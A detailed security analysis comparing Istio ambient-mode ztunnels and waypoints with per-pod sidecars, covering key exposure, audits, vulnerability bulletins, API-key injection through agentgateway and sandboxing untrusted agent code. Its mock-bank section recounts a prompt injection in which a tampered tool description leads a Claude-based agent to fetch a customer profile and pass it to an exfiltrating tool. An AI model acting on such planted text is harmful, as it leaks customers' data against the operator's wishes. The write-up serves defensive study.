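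Solo.io is testing a form of egress control that needs no separate gateway pod. The ztunnel normally sends traffic from inside the application pod's network namespace, so a network policy based on the pod's address can't distinguish traffic that went through the ztunnel from traffic that bypassed it. According to *Overview of egress gateways*, Solo's version sends external traffic from the ztunnel's own namespace, so an operator can block all direct external access from application pods. It can also refuse connections to any destination that isn't in the mesh's registry. The feature is in alpha and requires an enterprise licence, whereas egress through a waypoint has been available since Istio 1.24.3.

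A gateway still has to let through the calls that checkout needs. If the rules allow the tax service, the attacker can call it with the shop's API key for as long as they control the pod. A waypoint can narrow this by allowing only certain HTTP methods and paths, but only if it can read the request. If checkout encrypts the connection itself, the waypoint can read little more than the destination. Checkout therefore usually sends plain HTTP, which the ztunnel protects on the way to the waypoint, and the waypoint starts the TLS connection to the tax service.

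## Is one proxy per node a larger risk than one per pod?

An attacker in the checkout container gains much more by compromising the ztunnel, which has keys for the whole node, than by compromising a sidecar. But the sidecar is much easier to compromise from there because it shares checkout's pod. Which design exposes more keys depends on how often an attacker who controls a pod can then take over the ztunnel, and there is little public evidence about that.

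### What each component gives an attacker

According to Istio, a compromised ztunnel gives the attacker control of the node's networking. The attacker can copy the ztunnel's keys and use them on other machines. They can also read or change anything that enrolled pods on the node send or receive, except data that the applications encrypt themselves. Policies on incoming connections no longer protect those pods, so if payments runs there, the attacker can send it a refund request regardless of the shop's rules. A compromised sidecar lets the attacker bypass only that one pod's policies.

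Istiod's node check still limits which identities the attacker can get. But attackers can often use the ztunnel's `SYS_ADMIN` capability to break out of a container, so a compromised ztunnel may well lead to a compromised node.

An attacker who controls the whole node gets every mesh key on it, whether the keys are in one ztunnel or twelve sidecars. They also get the API keys and passwords in the node's pods, and control of any waypoint or istiod pod running there. Istiod would be the worst loss, so operators should keep it off nodes that run ordinary applications.

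| Component taken over | Mesh keys the attacker can copy | Traffic the attacker can read or change |
|---|---|---|
| Sidecar | One pod's | One pod's |
| Ztunnel | Those of all enrolled service accounts on the node | That of all enrolled pods on the node |
| Waypoint | Only the waypoint's own | All requests to the services behind it |
| Node | All those on the node | All traffic on the node |
| Istiod | None needed, since it can sign new certificates for any identity | Potentially all mesh traffic, since it configures the proxies |

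### Buoyant's case and Istio's

Buoyant makes Linkerd, which runs one proxy per pod, and sells an enterprise version of it. Buoyant's *Linkerd vs Istio Ambient Mode* (2026) argues that any problem with a node's single ztunnel process affects every tenant on the node, because every workload there depends on it. A failed Linkerd proxy affects only one pod.

Istio's release notes support this argument as far as outages are concerned, since they include fixes for three bugs in components that serve a whole node. Istio 1.26.3 fixed a bug that could leave a deleted pod on the list that istio-cni sends to the ztunnel, which prevented the ztunnel from becoming ready. Istio 1.31 fixed another in which deleting a pod while the ztunnel was reconnecting could permanently block the channel between the ztunnel and istio-cni. The same release fixed a crash in the istio-cni agent when two pods joined the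 mesh at the same time.

Buoyant concedes that a node proxy costs less if an organization needs only mTLS and connection-level rules, and that operators can upgrade ztunnels without restarting applications. It doesn't address the main security argument for ambient mode, that an attacker in an application's pod can steal the key from a proxy in the same pod.

Istio's side has commercial interests too, since Jackson and colleagues work for Google and the mesh vendor Solo.io. They accept that an attacker who compromises a ztunnel could steal every identity on the node, and they recommend protecting it as carefully as the kubelet or the Linux kernel. But they expect such attacks to be rarer, because the ztunnel leaves out the HTTP processing where most of Envoy's past vulnerabilities were. They also point out that a serious flaw in one sidecar is probably present in every other sidecar in the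 mesh. The ztunnel has no cluster-wide credential, so compromising one exposes only the identities on its node.

Buoyant's figure of one pod holds for an isolated crash but not for a bug that an attacker can trigger at will, so the point about repeated flaws is a good answer to it. But that point also applies to ztunnels, because every node runs the same program. Any pod that can reach port 15008 on an enrolled pod can send data to the ztunnel on that pod's node. If the ztunnel's handling of TLS handshakes had an exploitable flaw, an attacker could take over one node's ztunnel after another. Istiod would still limit what each ztunnel could request, but the attacker would collect the keys of every node they reached.

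Memory safety gives the ztunnel an advantage over Envoy but not over Linkerd, whose proxy Buoyant also wrote in Rust. Linkerd's proxy processes HTTP in the application's pod, and the ztunnel's advantage over it depends on the ztunnel staying small. Solo.io's *Release notes* for its commercial product mention "ztunnel L7 access logs", which suggests that Solo's version reads some HTTP. Claims about the open-source ztunnel's small attack surface may therefore not all apply to Solo's version.

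### A simple model

A little arithmetic shows how the number of identities on a node affects the comparison. The probabilities below are illustrative, not measurements.

Suppose an attacker controls one pod on a node where pods use *s* different identities. The attacker takes over the whole node with probability *k* and, independently, the ztunnel (if there is one) with probability *z*. The model's output is the number of identities whose keys the attacker can copy.

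With sidecars, the attacker always gets the pod's own key, as Istio advises operators to assume. They get the other *s* − 1 keys only by taking over the node:

Expected loss with sidecars = 1 + *k*(*s* − 1)

With a ztunnel, controlling the pod yields no key, but taking over either the ztunnel or the node yields all *s*. The probability that at least one of these happens is *k* + *z* − *kz*, where subtracting *kz* avoids counting the overlap twice:

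Expected loss with a ztunnel = (*k* + *z* − *kz*)*s*

The ztunnel loses fewer identities when the second expression is smaller than the first. Subtracting *ks* from both gives *zs*(1 − *k*) < 1 − *k*, which simplifies to *z* < 1/*s*. The probability of losing the node cancels because that loss is the same in both designs.

If the node has 12 identities, *k* is 2% and *z* is 1%, the expected loss is about 1.22 identities with sidecars and 0.36 with a ztunnel. The expected loss would be lower with the ztunnel as long as *z* stayed below about 8.3%. The table shows results for different numbers of identities, with *k* and *z* unchanged.

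| Identities on the node | Expected loss with sidecars | Expected loss with a ztunnel | Ztunnel loses fewer if *z* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.02 | 0.06 | 50% |
| 12 | 1.22 | 0.36 | 8.3% |
| 50 | 1.98 | 1.49 | 2% |
| 100 | 2.98 | 2.98 | 1% |

The averages don't show that the worst case is about 50% more likely with a ztunnel. In the 12-identity example, the attacker gets all twelve keys 2% of the time with sidecars and 2.98% of the time with a ztunnel. However, the ztunnel avoids the small loss that is nearly certain with sidecars.

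That matters because some identities are worth much more than others. If each identity is weighted by its value, the ztunnel does better only when *z* is below the compromised pod's share of the total value on the node. Suppose an attacker is in the catalog pod, which shares a node with payments, and the payments identity is worth 200 times as much as catalog's. Catalog's share is then about 0.5%, so sidecars do better when *z* is 1%. The expected loss is 5 times the value of catalog's identity with sidecars and about 6 times with a ztunnel.

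Operators can change this by dedicating nodes to particular workloads. In the shop's cluster, node C runs the reports pod and four agent pods that share one identity, so *s* is 2. Moving reports to another node reduces it to 1. A stolen ztunnel key would then give the attacker an identity that their pod could already use, though they could use it from elsewhere. Dedicated nodes also help with sidecars, because an attacker who escapes to the node finds no other identities there. The drawback is that other workloads can't use the spare capacity on a dedicated node.

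### What the model leaves out

In the model, an attacker in a sidecar pod always gets the key. This is Istio's planning assumption, not an observed rate. If the attacker succeeds only half the time, the threshold for *z* also halves. With 12 identities, it falls from 8.3% to about 4.2%.

Treating *k* and *z* as independent also understates the ztunnel's risk. Its privileges could help an attacker take over the node and get the API keys and passwords in every pod, a loss the model doesn't count. If several pods on a node are hostile, each is another chance to attack the same ztunnel.

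However, the model leaves out attacks that arrive over the network. An attacker could use a crafted HTTP request to exploit a flaw in the payments sidecar without first compromising the payments application, and the same request might work on every other sidecar that accepts HTTP. A ztunnel forwards the request without parsing it.

The model also leaves out outages, waypoints, and traffic that the attacker can read without copying a key. It still shows that twelve keys in one process aren't automatically worse than twelve keys in twelve pods. Which is worse depends on *z*, and the most direct public evidence about *z* is a code audit.

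### The Trail of Bits audit

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation paid the security company Trail of Bits to review the ztunnel. Two consultants spent the week of 9 December 2024 on it, for a total of two engineer-weeks. Franco and Alws (2025), in *Istio Ztunnel Security Assessment Summary*, report no significant flaws that could affect confidentiality or integrity. They found the code well structured and sparing in its use of `unsafe`, the Rust keyword that permits operations the compiler can't check for memory safety. They had three findings:

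- The project had no automated way to update vulnerable libraries, which they rated medium severity. A scan found three distinct known vulnerabilities in the libraries the ztunnel used. One, in the TLS library rustls, could let a remote attacker cause a panic, which is how Rust code stops when it meets an error it can't handle.
- The tests missed some of the code that handles errors. This was informational, meaning that it posed no immediate risk.
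- The auditors knew of no fuzz testing, which means feeding a program large amounts of malformed input, for a third-party parser that reads the `Forwarded` header in HBONE requests. This was also informational.

For the second finding, Franco and Alws used mutation testing, in which a tool makes a small change to the program, such as reversing a comparison, and then runs the tests to see whether any fail. The tool made 1,841 changes, and no test failed for 418 of them, or about 23%.

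*Istio publishes results of ztunnel security audit* (Box, 2025) reports that Istio's developers responded to all three findings by adopting an automated update service, replacing two unmaintained libraries, and writing their own header parser with a fuzz test. The announcement is subtitled "Passes with flying colors," and Box works for Solo.io.

The announcement makes some stronger claims than the audit. Box says there was no suggestion that an attacker could reach the vulnerable library code through the ztunnel, but Franco and Alws had not fully investigated that. Box also says that the gaps in the tests concern test code and code that doesn't affect correctness. But one of the changes the tests missed makes the function `clear_all_policies` do nothing, and another does the same to a function that reconciles the ztunnel's record of its pods' proxies. There may be good reasons why neither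 change matters, but from their names, the functions don't look like test code or logging.

Automated updates haven't entirely solved the library problem. Chainguard's *CGA-vmmc-g25h-f793*, an advisory for its packaged copy of the ztunnel, describes a medium-severity flaw in a data-format library. Chainguard couldn't fix the flaw by itself because the ztunnel depended on an old version of a profiling tool that required the vulnerable library. A newer version of the tool was available, but ztunnel 1.26.2, released after the audit, still used the old one.

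The auditors excluded the raw socket code from their manual review of incoming traffic, and they didn't review the code in Istio's main repository that interacts with the ztunnel. This is the audit's most important limit, because ambient mode's separation depends on both. The wrong-identity bug that Istio fixed in version 1.31 was in istio-cni, which is part of the code they left out.

The review is therefore good evidence that the ztunnel's policy, TLS and certificate code had no obvious serious flaws in December 2024. It doesn't provide a value for *z*, and the ztunnel has had two years of changes since.

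### Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026

Istio's security bulletins cover vulnerabilities in its own code and in Envoy, so they offer a rough check on the claim that the ztunnel has fewer flaws. Istio's *Security Bulletins* index lists the first five of 2026, and a sixth followed, for a total of 44 entries. Any split of these entries between istiod and Istio's other parts is approximate, because the bulletins don't always name the component and two entries may overlap.

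| 2026 bulletin | Envoy | Istiod | Other parts of Istio | Ztunnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001, 10 March | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 002, 21 March | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 003, 20 April | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 004, 4 June | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 005, 24 June | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 006, later in 2026 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 34 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The same pattern held in 2024 and 2025. The index attributes all ten bulletins from those years to flaws that Envoy reported, and one of them also to flaws in the Go language.

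Most of the 34 Envoy entries concern HTTP or features built on it, which fits what Jackson and colleagues wrote in 2022. For example, a flaw in Istio's bulletin of 4 June 2026 let an attacker without credentials exhaust Envoy's memory by sending large cookie headers. The ztunnel never reads an application's cookies. But some flaws affected tasks that any mTLS proxy must perform. One of the fifteen flaws in Istio's bulletin of 24 June 2026 could make Envoy misread the name in a peer's certificate.

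The flaws in istiod affect both sidecar and ambient meshes, since both rely on it. The most severe, which Istio (2026) scored 8.7 out of 10, involved the keys that proxies use to check users' login tokens. If istiod couldn't download those keys, it fell back to publicly known default keys, so an attacker could forge a token. Another flaw, described in Istio's April 2026 bulletin, let a service account with a carefully chosen name get past an authorization policy, because istiod treated dots in account names as wildcards.

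One entry, Istio's bulletin of 21 March 2026, concerns a design behavior rather than a coding mistake. Someone with permission to create routing rules in one namespace can redirect traffic from pods anywhere in the mesh. Istio's maintainers consider this expected behavior and recommend a newer routing interface where tenants don't trust each other. The attacker can't bypass mTLS or the policies at the real destination.

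According to Istio's sixth bulletin of 2026, sidecars sent traffic in plaintext when an operator required TLS to a service but the CA certificate needed to verify the service's certificate was missing, while gateways blocked the traffic.

These numbers support the claim that Envoy has more known flaws than the ztunnel, but they are much weaker evidence of how many unknown flaws each has. Envoy is larger, has been in use for longer and attracts more researchers. Istio also lists flaws in Envoy features that a typical mesh may not use, such as HTTP/3. Many of the entries describe crashes, which would interrupt a service without exposing its key.

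The bulletins are also incomplete. Istio described the wrong-identity bug in the release notes for version 1.31 but not in any of the six bulletins, though the bug affected the property that ambient mode depends on. The release notes for Istio 1.29.3 list a fix for a vulnerability that let a workload read the proxy configuration of other namespaces, but the bulletins omit both that vulnerability and the flaw that Chainguard tracks.

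The Envoy flaws most clearly affect maintenance. An operator who runs sidecars has to restart every application pod to install a new Envoy, and two of the 2026 bulletins came only 20 days apart. In ambient mode, the operator replaces Envoy only in waypoints and gateways. However, Buoyant says ambient operators have to keep istiod, the ztunnels and the waypoints on compatible versions, and expects this work to matter over 8 to 12 upgrade cycles a year. For a mesh with few or no waypoints, the reduction in urgent restarts seems to matter more.

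### Waypoints bring back the HTTP parser

The Envoy flaws still matter in ambient mode if the shop uses a waypoint, for example to limit checkout to `/charge`.

In 2022, Jackson and colleagues planned to give each service account its own waypoint. They argued that combining several identities' HTTP rules and custom code in one proxy risked "total proxy compromise at worst". Istio now lets the operator choose whether identities share a waypoint. Córdoba (2026) explains in *Closing the Gap* that a waypoint can serve a namespace, a service or specific workloads. Buoyant describes one per namespace as typical. In the shop, such a waypoint would handle requests to checkout, payments and catalog.

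An attacker who compromises that waypoint can read, change or drop all of those requests. Istio says this doesn't let the attacker impersonate the applications, which is true of their certificates because the waypoint doesn't have their keys. But the ztunnel in front of payments trusts the waypoint's checks, so it would deliver a refund request from the attacker. If payments reads the caller's name from the header that waypoints can add, the attacker could put any name in that header.

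Sidecars limit this kind of attack better than a shared waypoint does. If catalog sends payments a malicious HTTP request, payments' own sidecar parses it, and a successful exploit exposes one payments pod. The attacker could repeat the exploit on other sidecars, as Jackson and colleagues warn, but would have to reach each one. If one waypoint serves the whole namespace, the same exploit exposes the requests sent to every service in it.

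The shop can avoid most of the difference by giving payments its own waypoint and letting less sensitive services share one. The operator can also put a waypoint on a node that runs no application code. Each additional waypoint uses memory and must be upgraded. If every service account gets its own, the shop returns to the 2022 plan, with one Envoy per identity but outside the application's pod.

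## Can a proxy outside the pod hold API keys as well as mesh certificates?

A proxy outside the pod can also hold API keys if it reads HTTP. The ztunnel doesn't read HTTP, so a waypoint or another egress proxy has to hold them.

The ztunnel uses a mesh key in a TLS handshake that it performs itself, regardless of what the application sends afterwards. An API key is part of the application's message, and model providers and code hosts usually expect it in an HTTP header, often `Authorization`. A proxy can't add a header to a request that it only copies as bytes. Solo.io's commercial ztunnel has the same limit. According to *ztunnel egress*, from Solo's documentation, its egress rules cover only the caller's identity and the destination's address and port.

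### One request to a model provider

Suppose the shop's four agent-runner pods use a model provider that bills the shop by API key. The engineers store the key in a Kubernetes Secret, an object meant for passwords and keys, and deploy a waypoint that can use it. *From Service Mesh to Agentic Mesh*, an article on Solo.io's site, describes this arrangement. A request would go like this:

1. The agent calls an internal name, such as `http://models.shop.internal`, over plain HTTP and without a key.
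2. The ztunnel on the agent's node intercepts the connection, finds that the name has a waypoint, and opens an HBONE tunnel to it with agent-runner's certificate.
3. The waypoint verifies the certificate, reads the request and checks whether agent-runner may use this provider.
4. If so, the waypoint adds the provider's key and opens a TLS connection to the provider.
5. The provider charges the request to the shop's account and replies, and the waypoint passes the reply back to the agent.

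The ztunnel encrypts the plain HTTP before it leaves the pod. An attacker who copies everything in the agent's container doesn't get the provider's key. They can still run up the shop's bill through the waypoint for as long as they control the pod, so a spending limit is useful. The article's example limits each service account to 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that providers bill for) an hour.

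The mesh certificate also means the agent doesn't need a secret to identify itself to the proxy. Baeke (2026), in *agentgateway*, describes a central Kubernetes gateway, shared by several agents, that checks a separate key for each one. Each key is still in the agent's pod, though someone who stole it could use it only at the gateway.

### Reading the request before encryption

The waypoint can add the API key only if it receives the request before it is encrypted for the provider. If the agent's client library opens its own TLS connection to the provider, the waypoint receives ciphertext. It can usually read the provider's host name from the handshake and refuse the connection, but it can't add the key, and the provider will reject a request without one.

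Many client libraries let the operator change the address they call, so switching to plain HTTP may take one setting. Some also refuse to start without a key, but a placeholder works if the waypoint replaces it. Solo's documentation page *About agentic mesh* says that agents "require no changes", which is true only of agents that already call a plain HTTP address. *AgentGateway as a direct egress forward proxy (Istio ambient)* (rvennam, 2026), a worked example that sends requests to GitHub, says more accurately that the workload has to call plain HTTP, which is fine when the operator controls the software.

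If the library requires HTTPS, the operator can use an intercepting proxy, which presents a certificate in the provider's name, signed by a CA that the operator runs. The agent's TLS connection ends at the proxy, which reads the request, adds the API key and opens a second TLS connection to the provider. Every pod must trust the operator's CA, and some programming languages use their own list of trusted CAs, which the operator must also update. A client that accepts only the provider's genuine certificate won't connect. The CA's private key is another secret to protect, because anyone who has it can impersonate any website to those pods. rvennam points out that products such as Squid and Zscaler handle this kind of interception.

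An ordinary forward proxy can't add an API key to an HTTPS request, because it only relays bytes after a CONNECT request. It can identify the client and approve the destination, but the TLS session runs between the client and the provider. If neither plain HTTP to the proxy nor TLS interception is practical, the key has to stay in the pod, and the best remaining protection is to restrict what the key can do at the provider.

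### Closing the other ways out

Code that bypasses the waypoint doesn't get the shop's key, but it also isn't subject to the waypoint's rules. An attacker could use their own API key for the same provider to upload the shop's data to their own account. All outgoing traffic therefore has to go through the waypoint, and ambient mode alone doesn't guarantee that.

The published examples differ in whether they restrict the pod's direct network access. rvennam's example declares GitHub to the mesh on port 80 only and has no network policy, so code in the pod could presumably call GitHub directly on port 443. *Ambient Egress*, a guide from the open-source agentgateway project, has an optional network policy that limits outbound traffic from pods in the agents' namespace to DNS lookups, connections to Istio's own components, and connections to port 15008 in the waypoint's namespace. Hostile code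 can try to connect to port 15008 directly, but it can't complete the handshake because it has no mesh certificate. An attacker can still leak small amounts of data through the names they look up in DNS.

The guide also marks the waypoint's HTTP port as internal, so operators can attach routing rules to it but the proxy doesn't listen on it. This is a useful precaution because a proxy that adds a valuable key to requests shouldn't have a port that accepts callers without certificates.

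### Keys that come back in the response

The agent reads whatever the provider sends back, so the response must not contain the key. To show which headers the proxy adds, rvennam sends a request to httpbingo.org, a test service that returns the headers it receives. The added headers in that example only name the caller and the proxy, but if the proxy had added an API key, the reply would have included it. A debugging page or an error message that quotes the request could also leak the key.

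The operator should therefore tie each key to one destination. The example configuration in *From Service Mesh to Agentic Mesh* does this by putting the reference to the key in a single provider's settings, so requests to other hosts don't carry the key.

An API may also let a caller create a new credential. The rules in rvennam's example limit the agent to `/zen` and paths that start with `/repos/`, but they allow any HTTP method. GitHub's call for adding a deploy key, an SSH key that gives access to one repository, is under `/repos/`. If the waypoint's GitHub token had administrative rights, a hostile agent could add its own deploy key and keep access to the repository after the operator deleted the pod. A token with fewer rights or a rule restricting HTTP methods would prevent this.

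Some authentication methods never send the long-lived secret. According to agentgateway's *Release notes*, version 1.5 can use a private key to sign a new token for each request, and Snowflake's database interface is one example of a service that accepts such tokens. If a service included the token in its reply, the reply would reveal only a credential that soon expires.

### Rules by caller and by tool

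Solo.io created agentgateway, the waypoint in most of these examples, and it is now a Linux Foundation project, as Cloud Native Now's *Istio Weaves 'Future-Ready' Service Mesh for AI* reports. It reads the request formats of the main model providers and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that agents use to find and call tools. An agent asks an MCP server for the names and descriptions of its tools, then calls one by name.

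Because agentgateway reads these messages, its rules can combine the caller's identity with the tool's name. In Solo's example, an agent called support-agent may use `get_me` and `list_issues` on a GitHub server, while release-bot may use `create_release` and `list_commits`. The waypoint removes all other tools from each agent's tool list and rejects calls to them. Several agents can therefore share one GitHub credential without each getting all of its permissions. The rules can also specify the server, which matters when two servers behind the same waypoint both have a tool called `search`.

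These rules identify the caller by its service account. Solo's article says the waypoint rejects a rogue agent even in the same namespace, but this holds only if the rogue agent and the permitted agent have different service accounts. The article also warns that if a company reduces the human user, the agent and the delegation between them to one service account, nobody can tell who did what. Its own examples still identify callers by service account alone.

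An operator can add the user's identity by having agentgateway check a signed login token (a JWT). This check became stricter in version 1.5. Earlier versions compared the token's issuer and intended audience with the policy only if the token contained them, so a token that left them out passed.

The proxy can also search prompts for patterns such as card numbers before the prompts leave the cluster. It scans tool inputs and outputs only if the operator enables this. Code could get a card number past the pattern match by encoding it first.

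### Open-source features and Solo's product

An operator can run agentgateway as a waypoint in at least three ways, and they don't offer the same features.

In the first, istiod manages the proxy. Istio 1.30 introduced this as an experiment, off by default and for gateways only, and version 1.31 added the waypoint role. Istio's *Use agentgateway* explains that istiod configures the proxy only through the standard Kubernetes Gateway API. The supported resources it lists cover routing, and none is for injecting provider keys from a Secret or for tool rules. A standard route can set a header to a fixed value, so an operator could perhaps write the key into the route, but then anyone allowed to read routes could read the key.

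In the second, agentgateway's own open-source controller manages the proxy. The open-source project's configuration format includes a setting that takes a provider's key from a Secret, and its policies can refer to the caller's SPIFFE ID. All the parts therefore seem to be available without a licence. However, the *Ambient Egress* guide demonstrates the route only with a test header and leaves credential injection as a later step, so an operator should test the combination before relying on it.

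Solo's commercial version is the third. *Solo Enterprise for Istio 1.30* announces that agentgateway is "now supported as a waypoint", but Solo's installation page, *Install agentgateway as a waypoint*, classes the feature as alpha and says Solo doesn't support it in production. The feature needs two licences and Solo's own distribution of Istio. A draft of the same page for version 1.31 still labelled the feature alpha.

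| Software | Keys from a Secret | Rules by tool name | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| agentgateway managed by istiod | Not among the supported resources | Not among the supported resources | Waypoint available since Istio 1.31, off by default |
| agentgateway with its own controller | Yes | Yes | Version 1.5, with a configuration format still numbered v1alpha1 |
| Solo's enterprise agentgateway as a waypoint | Yes | Yes | Alpha, with two licences required |

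The Agentic AI Foundation's *Envoy AI Gateway becomes Agent Router and joins AAIF* (2026) describes an open-source proxy that, like Solo's, manages provider credentials. It is built on Envoy and has stable 1.x releases. Some agent platforms have their own credential proxies.

### A mock bank with a compromised tool

*When your AI agent's vendor gets compromised* (O'Rourke, 2026) is the most detailed public demonstration of these controls. O'Rourke, who works for Solo.io, built a fictional bank on a laptop with three AI agents and four tool servers, including a currency converter from an outside vendor. A customer asks the support agent for their balance, their recent transactions and the balance in dollars. Normally, the agent replies that they have £4,287.55, or about $5,445.19.

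O'Rourke then simulated an attack on the vendor. He replaced the converter's container image with a malicious one under the same version number, so the bank's configuration files and its catalogue of approved tools didn't change. The new tool's description included a claim that payment regulations required the customer's full profile. The agent, which used one of Anthropic's Claude models, acted on the claim by fetching the profile from the bank's account server and passing it to the converter. The converter sent the profile to a mock attacker, and the customer got the same answer as before.

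For the last run, O'Rourke added an Istio authorization policy that denied connections from the bank's namespaces to the attacker's. The ztunnel reset the converter's connection before any of the profile got through, and the attacker's log stayed at 20 lines. The policy stopped only that last step, because the attack still worked on the model and the profile still reached the vendor's code. The policy contained the damage because the converter ran inside the bank's cluster. If the vendor had hosted the converter, the profile would already have left the cluster.

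The rule would also have missed a real attacker, because it names the attacker's Kubernetes namespace and, according to the demonstration's landing page, *TrustUsBank*, a server on the internet doesn't have one. The block also depended on the mock attacker being in the mesh, because the receiving ztunnel enforces the policy (Istio, *Use Layer 4 security policy*). A diagram in the demonstration's walkthrough, O'Rourke's *Single-cluster Solo Enterprise for Istio + kagent*, labels the attacker as outside the mesh, but the installation script on the same page enrols its namespace. The walkthrough also prints a different rule, attached to the converter. That rule would cover only incoming connections, so it couldn't have stopped the converter from sending data out.

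*TrustUsBank* suggests better rules for production. An egress waypoint could let the converter reach only the exchange-rate service it needs, which would block an attacker's server even if the bank didn't know its address. Agentgateway could also reject any call to the converter that includes a customer profile. An attacker who controls the tool can give that argument an innocent name, so the page also recommends searching the contents for personal data.

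Rules by tool name would have done little here, because the attack didn't add a tool. It changed the description of one that the agent already used, and the other tool it needed, `get_profile`, was on the bank's published list of allowed tools. *TrustUsBank* nevertheless claims that filtering at the gateway would defeat the attack by itself, because the gateway would block a new, unapproved tool. The bank's list also has a separate condition that matches any tool call, and in Solo's other examples a request has to match only one of the listed conditions. If the same is true here, the list allows every tool on that server.

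O'Rourke writes that everything he used is open source, whereas *TrustUsBank* lists Solo's enterprise versions. The blocking rule is a standard Istio resource, so it would presumably work with either. The larger limitation is that a vendor's employee chose the attack, the target and the defence. His case shows that the ztunnel can enforce a rule when the model has been fooled, but not how often real attacks would trigger such a rule. It also doesn't test whether a waypoint can protect API keys. In the main demonstration, kagent, the software that runs the agents, holds the Anthropic API key, and the proxy for model traffic is left to a separate exercise.

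### Where the API keys end up

Unlike a ztunnel, a waypoint can run on a different node from the pods it serves. If the shop puts the waypoint on a node without agents, an attacker who breaks out of an agent's container and takes over node C gets agent-runner's mesh key but not the model provider's API key. The attacker can still use the API key through the waypoint until the stolen certificate expires or the operator blocks agent-runner.

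The operator can easily lose that advantage. Kubernetes may schedule the waypoint on node C unless it is configured not to. Anyone who can create pods in a namespace can mount the Secrets stored there, so the key should be in the waypoint's namespace, not the agents'. The controller that configures the proxy presumably has to read the Secret too, so it also needs protection.

A waypoint also holds the API credentials of every workload it serves. If one waypoint serves a namespace of agents, it might have a model provider's key, a GitHub token and a password for a customer database. An attacker who takes over the waypoint gets all of them. Short certificate lifetimes and istiod's node check limit the loss from a compromised ztunnel, but they don't apply to these credentials, which the operator supplies.

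The waypoint is also more exposed than the ztunnel because it has to parse HTTP, MCP messages and several providers' request formats, and hostile code in an agent's pod can influence all of that input. Version 1.5 of agentgateway added support for Google's Gemini format and a translation from one of Anthropic's formats to one of OpenAI's. These features add code to a process that holds long-lived keys. A flaw there could expose the keys, much as a flaw in a shared Envoy waypoint exposes traffic.

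Concentrating keys in a waypoint is riskier the more different keys it holds. If all four agent-runner pods would otherwise hold a copy of the same provider key, moving it to a waypoint leaves one place to steal it from instead of four, and exposes no additional credential there. If the agents use different credentials, an attacker who compromises a shared waypoint can get all of them, so the most valuable ones justify a waypoint of their own.

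## What changes when the workload is untrusted agent code?

Service meshes were built for trusted services like checkout, which attackers only occasionally compromise. The four agent-runner pods on node C run code that a language model has just written and nobody has reviewed, so the operator has to treat each pod as compromised as soon as its container starts. Intrusions are also harder to detect, because an agent doing its job may install packages, search files and call unfamiliar services, as an intruder would.

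Short-lived pods make a stolen sidecar key more useful. A copied checkout key works for about 18 hours after its pod has gone, on average. If the shop starts a new agent pod for each ten-minute task, each pod's sidecar gets a fresh 24-hour certificate, so a copied key works for almost 24 hours after the pod has gone. Every agent pod has the identity agent-runner, so the thief can also impersonate later agents. In ambient mode, the code can use that identity for only ten minutes unless it takes over the ztunnel or the node.

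But each new pod is also another opportunity to attack the ztunnel. If node C runs 500 agent pods in a day, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of taking over the ztunnel, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 39%. Real attempts aren't independent, since an exploit either works on that version of the ztunnel or doesn't. Still, any comparison with the 1/*s* threshold should use the chance of a takeover over a whole day or week, not the chance for a single pod.

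### A shared kernel between the agent and the keys

An agent in an ordinary container shares a Linux kernel with the ztunnel on its node, and that kernel keeps each from reading the other's memory. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* explains why the shared kernel is a weak barrier against untrusted code. The runtime that starts containers often runs as a privileged user and has access to most of the kernel's system calls. A flaw in the runtime or the kernel could let a process escape its container, and a malicious tenant could then read another tenant's data in memory or on disk. Such an escape could also expose the ztunnel's keys, which are held in memory. Attackers have escaped from containers before, and capable AI models can now look for flaws that make escape possible.

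Operators who run untrusted code therefore often add a stronger sandbox. gVisor, an open-source project from Google, runs a second kernel as an ordinary program between the application and the node's kernel. This second kernel handles most system calls itself, so the application has little direct contact with the node's kernel. Kata Containers runs each pod in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Google's product for isolating agents, GKE Agent Sandbox, uses gVisor, according to Cloud Native Now's *Google Extends Kubernetes Service to Safely Run Agentic AI Workloads*.

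A sandbox protects the node's kernel, but it doesn't protect services that the agent can reach over the network. Google Cloud warns that an attacker can try to break out through flaws in those services, and that operators must secure each one separately. The ztunnel would be one such service, and the cloud's metadata server at 169.254.169.254 is another. The metadata server can reveal details such as the project and node names, and Google recommends blocking access to it with a network policy.

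Sandboxed code still shares a processor with everything else on the machine. Some attacks infer a program's data from traces it leaves in a processor core that the attacker's code also uses. Google configures gVisor to limit which programs can share a core at the same time. Running the proxy on another machine avoids this problem.

### Why gVisor may bypass the redirect rules

Ambient mode assumes that the application's connections pass through the node's kernel inside the pod's network namespace, where istio-cni writes its redirect rules and the ztunnel opens its listening sockets. gVisor has its own network stack, netstack. According to gVisor's *Networking Guide*, the sandbox starts in the pod's network namespace, copies its addresses and routes, and then builds and reads packets itself. It sends and receives all non-localhost traffic as complete packets through a single raw socket.

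The pod then has two network stacks. The agent's connections exist in gVisor's, while the redirect rules and the ztunnel's listeners are in the node kernel's. Linux applies redirect rules as its own IP layer processes a packet, and a packet written straight to the network device skips that step. If nothing else intervenes, the following would probably happen when the shop enrols a gVisor pod:

- The istio-cni agent writes its rules and the ztunnel opens its ports without an error, because the namespace exists.
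- The coding agent's outgoing connections leave the pod without going through the ztunnel, and so without mTLS or an identity.
- Plaintext connections to the pod reach the application without passing the ztunnel's policy checks.
- Other ztunnels try to reach the pod on port 15008, as istiod has told them to, but nothing in gVisor's stack is listening there.

Istio's published tests don't show whether this is right. When Istio moved redirection into the pod in version 1.21, it tested the change with several cloud providers and network plugins, but its list doesn't include gVisor or Kata.

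The closest public test concerns Linkerd, whose sidecars also depend on redirect rules. In *Linkerd with gvisor runtime class*, a thread on Buoyant's forum, ryant (2026) describes trying to add Linkerd to an agent sandbox that used gVisor. Linkerd's setup container couldn't write the rules, because gVisor doesn't give it the `NET_ADMIN` capability. ryant then switched to Linkerd's network plugin, which writes the rules from outside, as istio-cni does. Linkerd's validator tests the rules by connecting to an outside address and checking whether the connection comes back to its own port. The validator timed out after ten seconds. The person who answered reproduced the failure, consulted Linkerd's maintainers and found no good solution.

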